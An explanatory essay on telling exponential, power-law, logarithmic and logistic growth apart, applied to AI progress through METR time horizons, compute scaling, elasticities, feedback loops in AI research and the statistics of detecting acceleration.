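# Exponential, power-law or logarithmic: how to judge the shape of progress

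## What exponential, power-law and logarithmic growth are

Exponential, power-law and logarithmic growth are three ways one quantity can grow as a second increases. In exponential growth, each equal increase in the second quantity multiplies the first by the same factor, as when savings earn a fixed rate of compound interest over time. In power-law growth, each doubling of the second quantity multiplies the first by the same factor. In logarithmic growth, each doubling of the second quantity adds a fixed amount to the first. Forecasters fit such curves to records of past progress and extend them into the future. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies of this method, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note that its success depends on choosing a suitable curve.

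Descriptions of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) differ on which curve it follows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of the tasks these systems can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, which supports calling progress exponential. A month earlier, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, had written in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Because those resources have grown exponentially, some commentators conclude that AI progress is linear in time and that calling it exponential is a mistake.

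Both descriptions can be true because they refer to different axes. METR plots task length, in hours of human work, against calendar time. Altman relates "intelligence", for which he gives no unit, to training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. The commentators keep his unitless intelligence but track it over time. If intelligence rose by one point a year and each point tripled the length of task a system could manage, intelligence would grow linearly while task length grew exponentially.

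Altman's essay contains three shapes. Besides the logarithm, he says that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which is exponential decline over time, and that the economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is super-exponential. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also describes more than one shape in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He refers throughout to "the exponential" of the technology, but agrees with other companies' finding that a model's results in mathematics contests are "log-linear in how long we've trained it".

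Four terms recur in this debate. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Loss is a language model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually scored by the percentage completed correctly. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates time horizons from success rates on tasks of many lengths.

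### The curves and their formulas

In the formulas below, x is time or an input such as compute, y is the output, and the other letters are constants.

Linear growth, y = a + bx, adds the same amount b for every unit of x.

Logarithmic growth has the formula y = a + b log x, where x is the input and y is the output. Going from 1 unit of input to 2 brings the same gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Solving the formula for x gives an exponential, so when output grows logarithmically with input, the input required grows exponentially with output. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes this exponential requirement for OpenAI's o1 model, whose accuracy on AIME, a set of hard mathematics problems for school students, rose in equal steps only as compute grew exponentially.

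A power law has the form y = ax^b. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, whatever the starting point. The exponent b is also the elasticity, so a 1% rise in x changes y by about b%. When b is between 0 and 1, returns diminish but never reach zero, and when b is above 1 they increase. When b is negative, y falls as x rises, which suits outputs such as loss.

Exponential growth is y = ae^(kx), where e is a constant, about 2.718, and k is the growth rate. The variable x is in the exponent, whereas in a power law it is in the base. Any growing exponential eventually overtakes any power law.

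Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises. The best-known case is hyperbolic growth, y = c/(s − x), which becomes infinite when x reaches s. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss it as a possible result of AI systems speeding up AI research, but add that in finite natural systems frictions usually lower the growth rate long before the infinite point, producing an S-shaped curve. Some superexponential curves, such as y = e^(x²), stay finite for every x.

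The logistic curve, y = L/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))), is the simplest form of that S-shape. L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, where y is half of L. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to an exponential with growth rate k. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, in which total cases multiply while most people are still uninfected and level off as fewer people are left to infect.

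The table gives one example of each curve, with constants that make all six start at 1.

| Curve | Example | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Logarithmic | y = 1 + log₂ x | 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Power law | y = x² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 64 |
| Exponential | y = 2^(x − 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| Hyperbolic | y = 8/(9 − x) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 8 |
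| Logistic | y = 100/(1 + 99 · 2^(1 − x)) | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 56 |

The speed of growth is a poor guide to the type of curve. At x = 2, four of the curves are nearly equal. At x = 4, the power law is twice as high as the exponential, and the hyperbolic curve is the slowest of the six. The hyperbolic curve doesn't catch up with the straight line until x = 8, but at x = 8.99 it reaches 800, while the exponential is at 254. Victor Lagerkvist similarly argues in *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress* (2023) that scientific advance comes in surges and so is not linear, but that many functions other than the exponential would fit that pattern.

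### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

The usual way to identify a curve is to find the axes on which it becomes a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the formulas shows which axes make each curve straight.

For an exponential, log y = log a + kx, so a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal axis is a straight line with slope k. In the table, the base-2 logarithms of the exponential row are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, which is x minus 1 in every column.

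A power law, y = axᵇ, can be written as log y = log a + b log x, so its graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope is the exponent b. For example, as x doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the base-2 logarithm of x² rises from 0 to 2, 4 and 6.

Logarithmic growth follows y = a + b log x, so it plots as a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the vertical axis is linear.

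Hyperbolic growth bends upwards on a plot of log y against x, where exponential growth is a straight line. Its reciprocal, 1/y, falls to zero in a straight line when plotted against x. A logistic curve starts out straight on the plot of log y against x and then flattens. Plotting log(y/(L − y)) against x makes the whole curve straight, but requires knowing the ceiling L in advance.

METR's claim rests on the test for an exponential. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the full paper behind METR's announcement, Kwa, West and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date. The line's slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

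The choice of axes also changes the impression a chart makes. The familiar chart of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes explosive growth look steady. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) contrasts it with the charts OpenAI published for o1, where a logarithmic horizontal axis makes strongly diminishing returns look steady. The essay also compares o1 with its successor, o3, on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The high-compute version of o3 cost about $3,000 per task and used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, but that gap took up only three divisions of the chart's horizontal axis.

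Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so no such line can stay straight forever. In repeated-sampling experiments, a model attempts each problem many times. Forethought finds that the lines from these experiments look straight between scores of about 20% and 80% but form an S-curve over the full range. It still counts these as logarithmic returns because most of the gains fall in the straight part. That is a reasonable summary of the middle of the range, but it doesn't justify extending the straight line to higher or lower scores.

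"Log-linear" can describe either exponential or logarithmic growth, so readers have to check which axis is logarithmic. In the convention that Forethought reports, a "log-linear" chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line on it means exponential growth. Amodei used the same word for scores that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training, which is logarithmic growth.

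### Doubling time and growth rate

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Its doubling time T is (ln 2)/k, or about 0.693/k, and over a period P it grows by a factor of 2^(P/T).

A quantity that doubles every seven months goes through 12/7, or 1.71, doublings in a year. It therefore grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or 3.28, which is an increase of 228%. A common shortcut divides 70 by the percentage growth rate to get the doubling time, but it works only for small rates. For 228% a year it gives 3.7 months instead of seven, while for the equivalent monthly rate of 10.4% it gives 6.7 months.

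*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes this conversion correctly but misdescribes the result. From a doubling every seven months, it derives growth of over 200% a year and concludes that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Doubling every seven months does give a factor of about 1,250 over six years. But METR's data track the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, and they don't define any sense in which a system that can finish a three-hour job is three times as capable as one that can finish a one-hour job. The paper does acknowledge that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

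Small errors in a doubling time also compound. Kwa and colleagues give an interval of 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to task length growing by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 a year. If the trend held for six years, task length would grow by a factor of roughly 560 to 9,400.

The other curves have no single doubling time. Successive doublings of the straight line y = x take 1, 2 and then 4 units of x, while those of the hyperbolic curve in the table take 4, 2 and then 1. Lengthening intervals suggest growth slower than exponential, and shortening intervals suggest superexponential growth.

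### What an exponential requires

A quantity y grows exponentially with x when its rate of increase is proportional to its current level, so dy/dx = ky. A bank balance at a fixed interest rate grows this way, because a balance twice as large earns twice as much in the following year.

The other curves don't meet this condition. For a straight line, the rate of gain is constant. For logarithmic growth, it is b/x, so the thousandth unit of input adds about a thousandth of what the first one did. For a power law, it is by/x, so it rises with the level y and falls with the input x. For hyperbolic growth, it is proportional to y², so it rises faster than the level. For a logistic curve, it is ky(1 − y/L), and the term in brackets shrinks to zero as y approaches the ceiling L.

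Lagerkvist applies the condition to training data. He argues that if language models improved exponentially with data, adding a single new text would significantly improve the model, which is absurd. But exponential improvement doesn't require a large gain from each text. If performance doubled with every billion texts, one more text would raise it by less than a ten-millionth of one per cent. The condition restricts how gains compare with one another, so in this example the next billion texts would have to add twice as much as the last billion did. Lagerkvist also observes that large increases in data bring modest increases in performance. This is direct evidence against exponential improvement, and a better argument for his conclusion that returns to data are logarithmic.

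Whether growth is exponential depends on what x is, so the condition must always specify it. METR's result means that, over six years, the time horizon grew each month by an amount roughly proportional to the horizon already reached. This does not imply that each further unit of compute had the same effect, because the amount of compute spent per month was also growing. Exponential growth over time also does not show that the output feeds its own growth, as a bank balance does through interest, because the growth may come entirely from outside causes.

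### Testing a short series

With only a few observations, simple arithmetic can replace the chart. If the observations are equally spaced in x, constant differences between successive y values indicate a straight line, and constant ratios indicate an exponential. If each x is double the one before, constant differences indicate logarithmic growth, and constant ratios indicate a power law.

Anthropic's revenue is one example. By Amodei's figures, it reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. It rose by $0.9 billion and then by $8 billion to $9 billion, so the growth was far from linear. It was multiplied by 10 and then by 9 to 10, which fits an exponential in time. The early part of a logistic curve fits equally well, and Amodei expects revenue to follow one because it cannot outgrow the economy. He guessed that the curve would bend somewhat in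 2026. These figures measure sales, not what the models can do. Amodei treats the spread of AI through the economy as a separate exponential that depends on the exponential progress of the technology itself.

When measurements are unevenly spaced in time, the ratios between them can make an acceleration look like a slowdown. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's time horizons as 40 minutes for o1 (released in December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon grew 4.5-fold over the first eight months and fourfold over the next six, so the doubling time fell from 3.7 months to 3.0. That is a slight acceleration, although the ratios alone suggest a slight slowdown. The newsletter also puts Claude Opus 4.6 at twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was released two months earlier. With GPT-5.2 included, the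 last two doublings took about four months and about two, so most of the apparent acceleration depends on the estimate for a single model.

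## How growth in the input shapes growth in the output

How fast an output grows depends on how fast its input grows and on how strongly the output responds. The elasticity measures that response, and one rule connects the three quantities:

output growth rate = elasticity × input growth rate

If compute grows by 2% a month and the elasticity of a model's performance with respect to compute is 0.5, performance grows by 1% a month.

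The rule follows from the chain rule of calculus. Let y = f(x), where the input x changes with time t. Then dy/dt = f′(x) · dx/dt. Dividing both sides by y, and multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by x, gives

(1/y) dy/dt = [x f′(x)/y] · [(1/x) dx/dt]

The left-hand side is the growth rate of the output. On the right, x f′(x)/y is the elasticity and (1/x) dx/dt is the growth rate of the input.

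The rule holds exactly for continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of growth factors. If compute grows fivefold a year, its continuous growth rate is ln 5, or 1.61. With an elasticity of 0.5, the output's continuous rate is 0.805, or a factor of 2.24 a year. Applying the elasticity to the annual percentage increase would halve 400% to 200% and wrongly give threefold growth.

When an output depends on several inputs, its growth rate is the sum of each input's growth rate times that input's elasticity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this rule to METR's time horizon. It treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The horizon's growth rate is then its elasticity with respect to effective compute times the sum of the growth rates of training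 compute and algorithmic efficiency.

### The six combinations

Logarithmic, power-law and exponential returns differ in how the elasticity changes as the input grows. Under logarithmic returns, y = a + b ln x, the elasticity is b/y, so it falls as output rises. Under a power law, y = ax^b, it is constant and equal to the exponent b. Under exponential returns, y = ae^(kx), it is kx, so it rises with the input.

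The output's growth rate also depends on how the input, x, grows. If x grows linearly, by c a year, its growth rate is c/x, which falls towards zero. If x grows exponentially, its growth rate is a constant g. Multiplying each elasticity by each of these growth rates gives the output's growth rate in six cases.

| Returns to the input | Input grows linearly | Input grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
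| Logarithmic | Output is logarithmic in time, with growth rate bc/(xy) | Output is linear in time and gains bg a year, with growth rate bg/y |
| Power law | Output is close to a power law in time, with growth rate bc/x | Output is exponential in time, with growth rate bg |
| Exponential | Output is exponential in time, with growth rate kc | Output is double-exponential in time, with growth rate kgx |

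A double exponential is an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, such as y = e^(e^t). It is one form of superexponential growth.

Output that grows exponentially over time can come from a power law in an exponentially growing input, or from exponential returns to an input that grows linearly. Identifying the returns therefore requires a record of the input as well as the output. The power-law row also covers falling outputs such as unit cost, where b is negative. If unit cost is a power law of cumulative production and production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially over time, a relationship economists call Sahal's identity.

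Whitfill and colleagues model METR's time horizon as a power law of compute. The horizon and the compute used for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If compute drove the horizon, the elasticity must also have been constant, which is true only of a power law. But any other quantity that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of researchers, would fit a power law too. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models within two families that share their training methods. The results were roughly consistent with a power law, but they don't treat this evidence as decisive.

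### What keeping pace requires

Output grows at a constant rate h only if the input grows at h divided by the elasticity, so the lower the elasticity, the faster the input must grow.

Under a power law with exponent b, the input must grow at a constant rate of h/b for the output to grow at rate h. The output grows exponentially for exactly as long as the input does. With an exponent of 0.5, the input must grow at twice the output's rate, so an output that doubles every year needs an input that quadruples every year.

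Exponential returns require much less input growth, because the elasticity rises with the input. Adding h/k units a year is enough, even though the input's percentage growth keeps falling.

Logarithmic returns require much more. The elasticity is b/y, so the input must grow at the rate hy/b, which rises in proportion to the output. Since the output is growing exponentially, the input's growth rate has to grow exponentially too. Solving y = a + b ln x for the input, with output on the path y₀e^(ht), gives

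x = e^((y₀e^(ht) − a)/b)

This is a double exponential. An input that grows at a merely constant rate falls behind, and output grows in a straight line.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, and a model gains 10 points on a test with no maximum score for every tenfold increase in compute. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so the score rises by about 7 points a year. Starting from 10, it reaches 17 after one year, 24 after two and 31 after three. Its percentage growth falls from 70% in the first year to 41% in the second and 29% in the third.

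For the score to double every year instead, it would have to go from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80. Those gains of 10, 20 and 40 points require compute to rise 10 times, then 100 times, then 10,000 times, or ten million times over the three years. At fivefold annual growth, compute rises 125 times in three years and takes ten years to rise ten million times. Fivefold growth is enough only at the very start, when the score is 10 and the required rate is equivalent to 4.9-fold growth a year. That rate reaches 24-fold at a score of 20 and almost 600-fold at 40.

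If output instead follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, fivefold annual growth in compute multiplies output by the square root of 5, or about 2.24, each year. An output of 10 becomes 22, 50 and 112 over three years. Fourfold annual growth in compute would double output each year.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the gains from more AI compute can continue only for a limited time, because inputs can't grow exponentially forever. This holds whether output grows logarithmically with compute or as a power law of it. Under a power law, exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in output, which shows no sign of the limit until growth in compute slows.

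### When input growth slows

When compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises linearly with time. Output that depends on compute then looks the same as output that depends on anything else that advances steadily. When compute growth changes, a trend that depends on it will bend, while others will continue, so a slowdown is more informative than several more years of steady growth.

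The table continues the example with two kinds of slowdown. In the middle column, compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year. In the last column, growth becomes linear. After rising from 1 unit to 5 in a year, compute keeps adding 4 units every year, reaching 9, 13 and 17.

| Returns to compute | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows twofold a year | Compute adds 4 units a year |
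|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 10 points per tenfold | +7.0 points a year | +3.0 points a year | +2.6, +1.6, then +1.2 points |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | × 2.24 a year | × 1.41 a year | × 1.34, × 1.20, then × 1.14 |
| Exponential | Annual factor keeps rising | Annual factor keeps rising, but more slowly | Same factor every year |

When compute growth drops to twofold a year, the annual gain in points under logarithmic returns falls to 43% of its former level. Under a power law, the continuous growth rate of output falls by the same proportion, and its doubling time lengthens from ten months to two years. The size of the bend in the trend therefore can't distinguish the two, but the shape before the bend can, because steady growth in compute produces a straight line under logarithmic returns and an exponential under a power law. The bend shows whether compute was driving the trend. Exponential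 returns are easier to recognise, because output keeps accelerating even after compute growth drops to a lower constant rate.

Growth in a second input can hide part of the slowdown. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in physical compute, this makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year, and the score in the example gains 11.8 points. If growth in physical compute slows to twofold a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows sixfold, and the score gains 7.8 points a year. The annual gain shrinks by about a third, whereas it would shrink by more than half if physical compute were the only input.

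Algorithms might not go on improving as before, however. Whitfill and colleagues assume that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also use compute. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ sets how much faster progress becomes with more experiments, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This ratio settles at a constant value only when the top and bottom grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A tends towards λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth of all research and training compute halves, the growth of algorithmic efficiency eventually halves as well, and so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

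OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, the model's forecast for the arrival of systems with a one-month time horizon moves from 2029 to 2033. The delay would be smaller if researchers' work also drives algorithmic progress and continues to grow, a case the paper sketches in an appendix. The main model also leaves out the possibility of AI systems doing that work themselves, in which case more capable systems would increase the input to further progress.

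### When output raises the input

In a feedback loop, output adds to the input that produced it, as when a company reinvests its earnings in more machines. Suppose output y is a power law of the accumulated input x, so y = x^r, and a fixed share s of output is added to the input, so dx/dt = sy. The input's growth rate is then sy/x, which equals sx^(r−1). Output grows at r times that rate, or rsx^(r−1), by the growth-rate rule.

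If r is below 1, returns diminish and this growth rate falls as the input accumulates. Growth continues but is sub-exponential, so the loop can't sustain an exponential on its own. If r is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises and growth is superexponential. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. If doubling all the inputs an economy can accumulate more than doubles its production, reinvestment can produce hyperbolic growth.

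Eliminating x gives the feedback equation

dy/dt = ky^p

with k = rs and p = 2 − 1/r in this particular loop. The growth rate of output is ky^(p−1), so p = 1 is the dividing line, and p passes 1 exactly when r does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists the solutions. Output grows linearly when p is 0, as the square of time when p is ½ and exponentially when p is 1. For any p above 1 it becomes infinite at a finite date.

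Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress with AI systems that do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. At first the hardware runs one system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the system's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If each further doubling requires twice as many papers as the one before, every doubling takes two months. If the requirement triples each time, from 2 papers to 6 and then 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each requirement is only 1.5 times the previous one, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

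If software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research, each efficiency doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress is sub-exponential, but it can still be fast. If the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so a first doubling of one month is followed by doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

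Logarithmic returns rule out such acceleration if research effort is proportional to the score, because the input's growth rate then falls towards zero. But effort could rise much faster than the score. Suppose that each tenfold increase in cumulative research adds 10 points, and that each 10 points make AI systems ten times as productive at research. Research effort is then proportional to cumulative research, which grows exponentially while the score rises in a straight line. If each tenfold increase added 12 points instead, effort would rise as the 1.2th power of cumulative research, and the loop would be superexponential. Judging whether the loop is superexponential therefore requires evidence on how research productivity depends on the score, as well as the curve of the benchmark score against compute.

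### The strength of the loop

Economists usually model research with an equation of the same form as Whitfill and colleagues', but with research labour L in place of compute for experiments, so dA/dt is proportional to L^λ A^(1−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, and growth is sub-exponential whenever ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the work, labour is proportional to their efficiency A. Ord shows that p is then 1 + λ − β, so growth is superexponential if λ is larger than β.

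This result depends on AI labour being able to make up for fixed compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case in which the two are poor substitutes, so fixed compute caps effective research effort however much AI labour is available. Growth could then be superexponential only if discoveries sped up later discoveries so much that a constant human workforce could produce such growth alone, which the paper finds fairly implausible.

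Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar point about the tasks within research. Efficiency gains let the same hardware do more of the tasks that AI systems can already perform, while capability gains let them perform more kinds of task. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute is spread over more tasks. Each kind of gain has its own returns, and growth accelerates only if the smaller value is above 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% intervals of both include values below 1. Growth accelerated without limit in 49% of his simulations. The efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that a small error in it could reverse the result.

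The elasticity of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) uses this product to measure the strength of AI feedback. For example, if a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.4%, and 1% more cumulative research improves AI by 1.4%, the product is 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham roughly calculates that present loops are also too weak to sustain one, but they appear to be strengthening.

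Forethought, by contrast, judges that returns to software research are probably above 1. The two findings are compatible because Forethought considers what would happen once AI systems did all AI research, whereas Cunningham's calculation covers loops in which humans still do much of the work. In a note for METR (2026), two of Cunningham's co-authors list shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but they don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

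A loop can accelerate without output reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord's counterexample is dy/dt = y ln y, which gives a double exponential. Its growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date.

Each feedback cycle also takes time, because developers have to train a new AI system before it can contribute to research. The feedback equation ignores this delay. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of improvements can occur before any given date. With p = 2, for instance, a fixed cycle time turns the hyperbola into a double exponential. Ord thinks cycle times will probably shorten for a while and then reach a minimum. If each cycle still improved AI by a constant factor, growth would be superexponential while the cycles were shortening, and then exponential at a faster rate than before.

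He also warns against inferring the long-run path from an elasticity measured over a limited range, because returns can change beyond that range. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but projecting it further requires an assumption about the form of the curve. Tadepalli's simulations assume that the elasticities are constant at every level of technology.

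## How much data it takes to tell the curves apart

Over a short enough range, every smooth curve is close to a straight line. Two curves from different families can therefore have the same level and slope in the middle of the data and differ only in how they bend. The gap between them grows roughly with the square of the distance from the middle, so it is small within the range of the data and much larger in a forecast beyond it.

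### Power law or logarithm

Under the power law y = x^0.05, each doubling of x raises y by 3.5%, so y rises from 1 to 1.413 as x goes from 1 to 1,000. A logarithmic curve through the same two end points gains 0.1375 for every tenfold increase in x.

| x | Power law | Logarithm | Power law relative to logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 10 | 1.122 | 1.138 | 1.4% lower |
| 100 | 1.259 | 1.275 | 1.3% lower |
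| 1,000 | 1.413 | 1.413 | equal |
| 1 million | 1.995 | 1.825 | 9% higher |
| 1 billion | 2.818 | 2.238 | 26% higher |

Over the thousandfold range, the two curves never differ by more than 1.5%. The gap looks larger when measured by the input required to reach a given value. The power law reaches 2.818 when x is one billion, whereas the logarithm reaches it only when x is about 17 trillion, or 17,000 times as much.

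For a power law with a small exponent b and an R-fold range of x, the largest gap inside the range is about (b ln R)²/8. With an exponent of 0.05, widening the range from a thousandfold to a millionfold quadruples the gap to about 6%. A steeper power law is much easier to recognise, since an exponent of 0.2 gives a gap of about 21% over only a thousandfold range.

The two forms belong to one family, which Box and Cox (1964), in *An Analysis of Transformations*, used to choose a scale for statistical analysis. It replaces x with

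(x^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not zero, and ln x if λ is zero

Subtracting 1 from x^λ and dividing by λ makes the family continuous. For x = 10, (x^λ − 1)/λ is 9 when λ is 1, 2.59 when λ is 0.1 and 2.44 when λ is 0.05, approaching ln 10, which is 2.30, as λ approaches 0. The model y = a + b(x^λ − 1)/λ is a straight line at λ = 1 and a logarithm at λ = 0. For other values of λ it is a power law plus a constant, and the constant disappears when a = b/λ. Analysts can therefore estimate λ and its margin of error instead of choosing between two labels. If the interval for λ runs from −0.05 to 0.1, the data are consistent with a logarithm and a range of power laws.

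Box and Cox mainly apply the formula to the output, and credit Box and Tidwell with transforming the inputs. When the output changes over time, the formula covers several of the growth curves. If the transformed output rises in a straight line, growth is linear at λ = 1, exponential at λ = 0 and hyperbolic at λ = −1. In the feedback equation dy/dt = ky^p, λ equals 1 − p, so a negative λ means superexponential growth.

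To estimate λ, Box and Cox fit the model at a series of trial values and plot the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under each fit. The values of λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest form an approximate 95% confidence interval. They warn against following the result blindly. If the analysis favours a square root but a logarithm is much easier to interpret, an analyst may reasonably use the logarithm. When the behaviour at extreme inputs is known, as it is for test scores that cannot exceed 100%, they also recommend models that reproduce it.

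### Exponential or logistic

A logistic curve starts out along an exponential and then falls below it. If E is the value of that exponential and L is the ceiling, the logistic curve is

y = E/(1 + E/L)

Its shortfall, (E − y)/E, equals y/L, the fraction of the ceiling reached. The curve is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the midpoint.

A ceiling is hard to detect from early data. Suppose two logistic curves start out on the same exponential, and the first has now reached 10% of its ceiling while the second has reached 1%. Their current values differ by only 10%, but the second curve's ceiling is 11 times as high. Fitting an exponential to the data would hide part of that 10% difference, because the fitted growth rate would fall slightly to match the slowdown.

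The slowdown can follow quickly. If the initial doubling time is four months, a logistic curve takes about 13 months to go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling and about another 13 to reach 90%. During that first rise, the logistic curve grows fivefold, while an exponential that keeps doubling every four months grows ninefold.

### Exponential or a power law in time

An output that grows as a power p of the time since some starting date can also resemble an exponential. If the record begins a time D after that date, the output at time t into the record, relative to its first recorded value, is (1 + t/D)^p. Its growth rate is p/(D + t), which hardly changes while t is much smaller than D. As D and p increase with p/D fixed at g, the curve approaches e^(gt).

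Suppose an output grows as the tenth power of time, and the data cover only years 20 to 23. The output quadruples over that period but stays within 2.5% of the exponential that joins the end points. By year 30, that exponential is 1.8 times as high as the power law, and by year 40 it is 11 times as high. Data from near the start would separate the curves quickly, because the power law's growth rate halves between years 1 and 2, and again by year 4. But a power law fitted only to late data leaves the starting date uncertain, and moving that date further back brings the fitted curve closer to an exponential.

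### How precisely data determine a bend

A test for acceleration adds a quadratic term to the exponential:

ln y = a + bt + ct²

Here t is time measured from the middle of the record. The growth rate is b + 2ct, so growth is exponential if c is zero and superexponential if c is positive. The precision of the estimate of c depends on the number of points n, the length of the record T and the noise s, the standard deviation of the errors in ln y.

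With time measured from the middle, t and t² are uncorrelated. The standard error of c is then s divided by the square root of n times the variance of t². For times that run evenly from −T/2 to T/2, the average of t² is T²/12 and the average of t⁴ is T⁴/80. The variance of t² is T⁴/80 − T⁴/144, or T⁴/180, which gives

standard error of c = s · √(180/n)/T²

With 15 AI models released over three years and a noise of 0.5, meaning a typical measurement is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.65, the standard error of c is 0.19. A doubling time of four months corresponds to an average growth rate of 2.08 a year. If c is two standard errors above zero, the growth rate rises from 0.92 at the start of the record to 3.23 at the end, so the doubling time shortens from 9 months to 2.6. At two standard errors, these data could not distinguish either that acceleration or the reverse, a slowdown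 from 2.6 months to 9, from a constant four-month doubling time.

The accelerating curve is about 25% below the best straight line in the middle of the record and 78% above it at the ends. These gaps are comparable to the error in a single measurement. But one year after the record ends, the curve is 8 times as high as the line, and after two years it is 84 times as high.

Particle physicists face the same problem when they measure a charged particle's momentum from the bend in its track. *Some Formulas for Estimating Tracking Errors* (Innes, 1992) gives the corresponding formula for a detector with evenly spaced layers. It has n + 5 in place of n, a correction that matters for short series whose first and last points lie at the ends of the range. With this correction, the doubling time in the example changes less, from roughly 8 months at the start to 2.7 months at the end.

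### Why a longer range helps more than extra points

The standard error of c is inversely proportional to the square of the record's length, but only to the square root of the number of points. Halving it requires four times as many points over the same period, or the same number of points over a period 41% longer. If points arrive at a steady rate, a longer record also contains more of them, so the variance of c falls as the fifth power of the length, as Innes notes for detectors with fixed spacing.

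The table keeps the noise at 0.5 and the average doubling time at four months. The last column gives the acceleration that corresponds to two standard errors.

| Points | Years | Standard error of c | Doubling time, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.192 | 9.0 to 2.6 months |
| 60 | 3 | 0.096 | 5.5 to 3.1 months |
| 20 | 4 | 0.094 | 6.3 to 2.9 months |
| 30 | 6 | 0.034 | 5.0 to 3.3 months |

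Adding one year and five models improves the estimate of c as much as adding 45 models within the original three years. The range of possible doubling times is still wider with four years of data than with 60 models over three years, because the same c changes the growth rate more over a longer period. Even six years of data do not rule out that the doubling time has shortened by a third.

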